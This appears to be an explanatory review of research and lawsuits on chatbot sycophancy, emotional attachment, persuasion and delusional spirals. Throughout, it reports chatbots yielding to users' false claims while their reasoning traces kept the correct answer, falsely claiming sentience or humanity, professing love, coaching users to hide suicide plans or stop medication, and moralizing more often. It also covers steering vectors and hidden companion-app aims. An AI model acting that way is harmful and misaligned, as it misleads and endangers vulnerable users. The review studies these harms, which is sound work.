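Users affect a chatbot's behavior through what they tell it. In the Nature study, adding a wrong belief to a question increased errors even in the original models, before warmth training. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three models to be warm instead of retraining them, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after warmth training. But it fell by up to 14 points in one model when the user also stated a false belief. A user who asks for a supportive friend in ChatGPT's custom instructions is giving a similar instruction, perhaps without expecting it to affect accuracy.

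Memory features can prolong the effect of a false belief the user mentioned only once. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Users are only partly responsible for how chatbots respond to them. Roose had not asked Sydney to declare its love. A user who says "I think the answer is London" is usually not asking the chatbot to agree. Developers decide how strongly their models react to such cues.

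### How sycophantic are the models of late 2026?

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tests what happens when a user refuses to accept a correct answer. Another language model plays the user and argues for up to 25 turns, choosing from 24 tactics and responding to the chatbot's latest message. Half of the 200 conversations begin with a question that assumes something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The rest begin with a request for advice that assumes a stereotype. The chatbot fails if it asserts the false or prejudiced claim as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of conversations each model failed.

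| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic. In 2% to 8% of the conversations about facts, the model did not give the right answer even at the start, and the table includes these as failures. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. People do have very long conversations about their own beliefs, even if few would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and a test that stops after five turns would miss many of the failures.

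Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models in October with a single line of pushback. Each model judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, then answered again after the user objected. The researchers repeated each test without the objection to account for answers that would have changed anyway. The results depended heavily on how the objection was worded. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 25.5 percentage points more often than without the objection, compared with 2.9 points for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another, Sonnet 4.6 showed the larger increase, at 15.2 points compared with 4 for Sonnet 5.

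Anthropic, which makes both models, reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 but that overly discouraging or moralizing replies had become slightly more common. Huang and Zhang's results support the claim about sycophancy for one kind of objection and contradict it for the other, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

Two of the 11 models were new, Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic's *System Card*, 24 July 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 3 September 2026). Opus 5 did not give way to either objection, even on stories where its own judgment had been divided. This is the best result for a recent model, but it shows steadiness rather than good judgment, because the stories have no agreed right answers and a model that never yields will also ignore good objections. Huang and Zhang added GPT-6 Astra after settling their main analysis and left it out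 of their overall comparisons.

### Does the system have a goal?

One sign that a system has a goal is that it changes its methods when circumstances change, in order to reach the same result. Training a chatbot on approval does not guarantee that it will have such a goal. Developers use the reward to adjust the model, and the chatbot can go on flattering people afterward out of something like habit. The company wants to prolong conversations, but the chatbot need not have that goal. Jessie's "one more thing" kept people talking even though it was a fixed sentence that the researchers had written.

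Tang and colleagues suggest that models do choose to please. They studied cases where models gave in, using reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer. In 50% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model and the type of question, the trace still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's trace described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the answer left the correction out. Ignorance doesn't explain why the models gave in in such cases. But a model could also have learned two separate habits, working out the facts and agreeing with insistent people, and the second could override the first in the answer without the model having any overall aim.

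Huang and Zhang's results fit the idea of separate habits somewhat better. The ranking of models by how much they yielded to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking by how much they yielded to a challenge, with an average correlation of −0.01. If every model had a general aim to please, stronger in some than in others, the same models should have yielded most in both cases. This is not conclusive, because a model might have that aim but treat only some objections as requests for agreement.

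A chatbot most clearly has a goal when its instructions contain one. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month with a companion chatbot called Day. The researchers had given Day a strategy for each conversation, such as pressing for more detail about feelings or changing the subject, and told the participants only at the end. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own." Some felt more in control after learning about the instructions, while others were disenchanted. Day pursued an aim and adapted to what people said, but the researchers had set that aim and could have replaced it by editing a few lines of text. A company can give a companion app a hidden aim just as easily, and users may mistake that aim for the companion's own personality.

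## What do experiments show that conversation with AI does to people?

A chatbot can change what people think or feel whether or not it has a goal of its own. Researchers test for such effects by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, or to no chatbot, and comparing the groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose to confide in a chatbot may already differ from those who do not, for instance in how lonely they are. Since 2025, randomized trials have covered personal quarrels, attachment, loneliness and political opinion. Some results appear to conflict, often because the researchers compared different things.

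### Judgment in personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorse users far more often than people do. They gave the models 11,587 prompts and used another language model to classify the replies. Their measure, the endorsement rate, is the share of replies that affirm what the user did, among replies that take an explicit position on it.

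On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The remaining 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues picked only posts whose writers readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

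The overall figure of 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of these three results and a relative increase over the Reddit readers' 0% is undefined. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general advice questions, compared with 39% for people. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint gave the overall figure as 50%.

These rates leave out most replies, which took no clear position. On the general advice questions, the typical model took an explicit position in only about 885 of 3,027 cases. The Reddit verdicts also reflect the norms of one community, although the result held when the researchers used paid online workers' judgments instead.

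Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such replies affect people. (The preprint had two, with 1,604 people.) In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. The table compares the people who received flattery with those who received criticism.

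| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute; the reply was either warm or machine-like | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute; the reply supposedly came from a person or from an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic experiment, at about one point on a seven-point scale for being right and half a point for making amends. After criticism, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% after flattery.

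A warm tone did not change either outcome. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Warnings may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 study of 2,800 people, tested different notices placed above a flattering chatbot, including one that described the harm sycophancy can do. The notices changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

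Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the flattering chatbot with similar questions. Companies that train chatbots on these ratings would reward the flattery that made people less willing to apologize.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without advice, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, using conflict scenarios with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the flattered group did not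 blame the other person more and was no worse at taking that person's perspective. Neither outcome measures willingness to apologize, but the result suggests that flattery alone has a smaller effect than the table implies.

### Decisions about money and policy

The best evidence that flattery does not generally distort choices comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which compared people who used a chatbot with people who had none. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing up an investment, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with another person. Before deciding, participants said which way they were leaning, for example toward giving a little or a lot. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot.

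People who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to a chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.) If flattery hardens opinions, they should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 experts for a prediction, and 82% expected people to move further apart.

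The chatbot did flatter people, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported their leaning. But it also brought up considerations they had missed, and it made them somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers instructed it to flatter more, people's views converged less, but they ended up no further apart than those of people who had not used a chatbot. Flattery therefore pushed people apart, as the experts feared, but useful information outweighed this effect.

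This does not refute Cheng and colleagues, because the decisions were different. Someone dividing up an investment has little reason to defend a first impression, but a person describing a fight with a sister may badly want to hear that the sister was at fault, and the chatbot has heard only one side.

The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether people like flattery, but the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than one that already flattered them moderately. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly saying that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People may like a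 fair amount of flattery without wanting ever more of it.

### "Wanting" without "liking"

Many people use chatbots for company, though estimates depend on the question asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of a representative sample of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

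Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. By other estimates, 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support and about 70% have used AI companions, though the 70% probably includes many who were only curious.

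Kirk and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user over several weeks. They needed versions of one model that differed in warmth and little else. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers found a pattern of numbers, a steering vector *v*, that makes the replies of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B more personal when added to its activations:

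new activations = original activations + λ × *v*

The multiplier λ sets the strength. The trial used five values, from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it express emotions and claim experiences of its own. At 0, the model behaved as usual. This method gives finer control than written instructions, and users cannot easily undo it by asking the model to behave differently.

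In a four-week trial, 2,028 adults talked to their version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants. People were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Yet those with a relationship-seeking chatbot felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, by an average of 6 points out of 100, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in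 seeking AI companionship.

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for this split between wanting and liking in each participant, taking sadness at the end of the week as a sign of wanting and ratings of the chatbot as a sign of liking. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, and both rose in another 45%.

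A relationship-seeking chatbot produced one more case of wanting without liking for every 23 people than a cold one did, an increase in risk of about 4 percentage points. When the conversations were also personal rather than political, there was one additional case for every 11 people, or about 9 points.

Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of dependency, but that is a strong term for what they measured. They measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and reported sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. This may reflect ordinary regret at the end of a pleasant month rather than addiction. Participants' behavior gives the finding some support, since 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. People who had only one conversation were less likely to do so than those who had twenty, but the researchers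 did not assign people to these groups at random.

People who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks ended with no better emotional or social health than people who used a colder one. Emotional health was measured by questions about anxiety, depression and well-being, and social health covered loneliness and contact with others. This shows that the added warmth had no lasting benefit, but not whether talking to a chatbot had one. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

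Attachment and engagement peaked at a λ of 0.5 rather than at the warmest setting, which put some people off. To see where commercial products stood, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. The average rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, more than halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version people became most attached to. The analysis does not include models from 2026.

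The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### Loneliness

The strongest evidence of a benefit is for short-term relief from loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas, who also led the study of goodbye messages, and three colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week of daily conversations, people also felt less lonely after each one. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which reviews this research, describes the relief as temporary and greatest when users feel heard by the chatbot.

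Longer trials have found smaller effects. In one of the largest, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or by voice, on personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is clearly due to the chatbot, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have had the same effect.

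In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw people less and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people had been at the start, but participants chose how long to chat, so someone whose month was going badly might have both talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier. Average use was also only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a companion chatbot.

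The differences between randomly assigned groups were less dramatic. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, voice users were a little less lonely than text users, but this advantage disappeared with heavier use.

A smaller trial, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), included people who did not use a chatbot. Researchers had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or to relationships with other people. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction,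 but it counts against the idea that companions are addictive for most people.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which researchers paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants, either for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change.

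Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot that answers practical questions can therefore remove a reason to talk to other people, even if it offers no companionship. This resembles the harm that Symons and Abumusab expected from software that attends meetings in people's place.

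The effect is small, however, and the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80, compared with less than $6 in the control group. About 26% of the control group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the others. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference and got similar results. They designed the trial to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on its result.

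Chatbots could also change how people feel about the company they already have. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who had a chatbot talked with it about personal matters every other day. People with a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others. The most likely explanation is that the flattering chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, so human company seemed less special. The effect appeared even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations.

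Surveys of people who already have AI companions cannot establish causes, but they cover stronger attachments than the trials do. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed answers from 467 people who used chatbots socially for an average of five or six hours a week. Those with the closest bonds felt much more cared for, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, report that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being, which they link to less contact with people.

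Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots and concluded that a chatbot tends to intensify its user's existing emotional state. If they are right, an average effect close to zero could hide benefits to some people and harm to others.

### Political persuasion

In the trials so far, researchers had not told the chatbot to change anyone's mind about a public question, except in the political conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Two research groups tested this kind of persuasion directly in studies published in December 2025.

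In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. GPT-4o moved people's opinions about 3 points further on a 100-point scale in a conversation than in a short written message on the same issue, a 41% larger effect. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

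Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most effective approach was to give people many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature), found that before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, more than television advertisements usually do. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. Here too, the chatbots persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing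 candidates made more inaccurate claims.

These effects are large for political persuasion, but a four-point shift in how someone rates a candidate rarely changes a vote. The participants were also paid to have the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. A company whose chatbot people already use every day would not have that problem. But ordinary chatbots do not seem to shift political views much when they haven't been instructed to. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment on four divisive issues in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes.

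### Rare harm, long use, children and other people

Even a large trial is likely to miss rare harm. Suppose that four weeks with a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one person out of 10,000. The chance that Kirk and colleagues' trial of 2,028 people would include no such case is (1 − 1/10,000)^2,028, or about 82%. But ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and one in 10,000 of them is 90,000 people. So a trial can find no harm on average even if chatbots cause severe crises in a very large number of people. Researchers also rightly build in protections that ordinary users lack. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the team, and people pressed it only for technical problems. Because of these limits, evidence about suicides and delusions has to come from other sources.

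None of the trials lasted long enough to show what years of use do. In the longest, people talked to a chatbot for four weeks, while the AI companions in Sahandi and Banks's survey were on average more than a year and a half old. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the reduction did not depend on hours of daily use. The effects may build up slowly, or people who signed up early may differ from those who came later.

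Kirk and colleagues admitted only adults, and the average age was about 40 in Fang and colleagues' trial and 38 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to assign 13-year-olds to a chatbot designed to seek their affection. But many teenagers already use such chatbots, and they are still learning how to make friends and settle arguments. The results for adults could understate the effects on teenagers or not apply to them.

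The trials also measured only the person who used the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they meant to make amends, but not whether the friend or partner they had quarrelled with received an apology. In *Futuring Social Assemblages*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 24 online graduate students to imagine AI as a part of social life. The students worried about people who would exchange messages with an AI user without knowing about the AI or agreeing to its use. Their answers identify a possible harm but cannot show how common it is.

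To measure effects on other people, researchers would need a different kind of trial. They would have to give a chatbot to everyone in some schools or workplaces and to no one in others, then track relationships as well as individuals.

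## How often does grave harm occur, and did the chatbot cause it?

Deaths and psychotic breakdowns are too rare for randomized trials to detect, so evidence about them comes from lawsuits, chat logs that users or their families have shared, and AI companies' analyses of their own traffic. A lawsuit can show in detail what a chatbot wrote to one person. Company data cover millions of conversations but rarely show what happened to users afterward.

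### The court cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after growing attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother sued the company in 2024. She alleged that he had withdrawn from offline life and come to see the chatbot as a romantic partner, and that it had encouraged him to kill himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but a federal judge rejected that argument at an early stage, according to Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026). Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled the case in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

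Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him practical help and urged him to keep his plans from his family. OpenAI does not dispute that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but denies that the chatbot caused his death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that he broke its terms of service. It also points out that he told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he had asked for help had ignored him.

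Both sides cite counts from the chat logs. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. His parents say it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did, and that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. These figures appear in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter article by Eliza Orlins, a public defender who is strongly critical of the company. The count of 1,275 is hard to interpret, because a reply that refers him to a crisis line may also mention suicide. The flags are more informative because, if that count is right, OpenAI's software detected signs of danger hundreds of times and the conversations continued. The logs that OpenAI submitted are under seal, so the public cannot check whether either side has quoted them fairly.

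Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o made a plan for her to stop taking her anti-seizure drug within weeks, advised her not to tell her doctors, and reassured her when she described confusion and lost time. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT and found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026).

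IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the medical examiner recorded the cause of Wan's death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older model that is no longer available. The company removed GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after she died, before anyone had found her.

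Two other cases concern children. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and released an unredacted complaint on 7 October. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the state alleges that chatbots insulted users about their looks and encouraged some to hurt themselves. In a 2025 email, a user told the company that a chatbot had written, "you are just a kid who have mental illness, good luck getting help". It is unclear how the chats the state quotes came about, and the complaint does not give every user's age. Character.AI has said that it prioritizes safety.

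In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old called Emma in the court papers sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, which she used on her school laptop. They allege that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She did not attempt suicide. According to Common Dreams, a Google spokesperson told reporters that the company shows crisis hotlines in its search products, including the AI features, but this reply does not address what Gemini allegedly wrote to Emma.

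A chatbot's claim to be human can also lead to a death. In August 2025, Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retiree in New Jersey whose thinking was impaired after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him on Facebook Messenger, assured him it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. The chatbot's role is unusually clear because he would not have made the trip without the invitation, but the fall was an accident.

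Some of the people who died had never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let the Soelberg estate's case continue alongside the Adams estate's. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that what caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as what caused Soelberg's.

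The largest group of victims comes from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026, six of them at a school, according to the authorities. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account for violent content. The company closed the account, but the shooter opened another. WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes 30 complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September, after seven victims' families had sued in April. They allege that executives overruled a recommendation to alert the police. OpenAI disputes their account of how it made the decision. Part of the case concerns whether OpenAI should have warned the police, rather than anything the chatbot wrote, so the court would have to consider whether the police could have prevented the attack.

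By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, Focal News, 2026), up from 13 at the end of January (*OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, Daily Journal, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these to earlier claims against Meta. The rulings described here concern procedure and early legal defenses, not whether a chatbot caused a death. The growing number of suits also doesn't show that harm is becoming more common, because publicity and lawyers' advertising bring in new cases too.

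### Inside 19 delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a chatbot and its user reinforce a false and increasingly grand or fearful belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 users who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm. Some had answered a call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

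After reading samples of the logs, the researchers defined 28 codes for things that users or chatbots do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. They had a language model apply the codes to every message. In a test sample, its labels matched those of most human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also checked every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and discarded 15% of those marked as suicidal and 38% of those marked as violent.

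More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages, telling one person that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". They misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. They professed romantic love or strong friendship to all 19 people, and misrepresented their sentience or abilities to all of them. About half of the logs involved a pseudoscientific discovery, such as faster-than-light travel. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

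The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. After the 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it 9.9% of the time. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often they encouraged violence after the 82 messages about violence toward others. One of the 19 people died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

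Conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Declarations of love may keep people talking, or the most committed users may be more likely to exchange them. We can't tell which from the logs. We also can't tell how unusual the chatbots' behavior was, because Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group. Some of their codes describe ordinary conversation. For example, the most common form of sycophancy besides grand significance was summarizing what the user had just said.

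Some of the same researchers then tested whether other models would do better in these conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 users. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another language model checked the reply for 16 behaviors. The table shows how often replies contained three kinds of behavior.

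| Replies from | Delusional content | Romantic or friendly attachment | Help with self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0% |

Every model did better than the original chatbots on these three measures, but much of that improvement comes from how the test was designed. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better even from the same model. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and it did far better when tested again. In the retest, it may also have lacked the memories and standing instructions it had in ChatGPT. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the retested GPT-4o is fairer, and the drop in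 delusional content is still large, from 50.3% to 15.6%.

Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment in 27% of its replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts. The people in these logs often had much longer conversations. The test does not include the leading models of late 2026, and it measures what models write, not the effects on users.

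### How common such conversations are

The largest study of ordinary use comes partly from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

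Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort their view of reality. It could pressure someone who cares about the forest into ranking economic needs above it, which would distort a value judgment. Or it could draft a public comment that does not reflect the person's position, which would distort an action if the person sent it.

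It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these distortions. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential to distort reality was rated severe most often, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two forms were rarer, at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, but this figure measures the user's condition rather than harm by the chatbot.

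About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, a user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

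These rates are rough. The "severe" category for reality includes made-up information as well as support for delusions. The rating model was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so many ratings could still be wrong. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the figure the researchers found. On the other hand, the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed any harm that appeared later. Their figures also apply only to Claude.

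The potential for disempowerment seems to have grown. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the increase was too gradual for their release to explain all of it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations.

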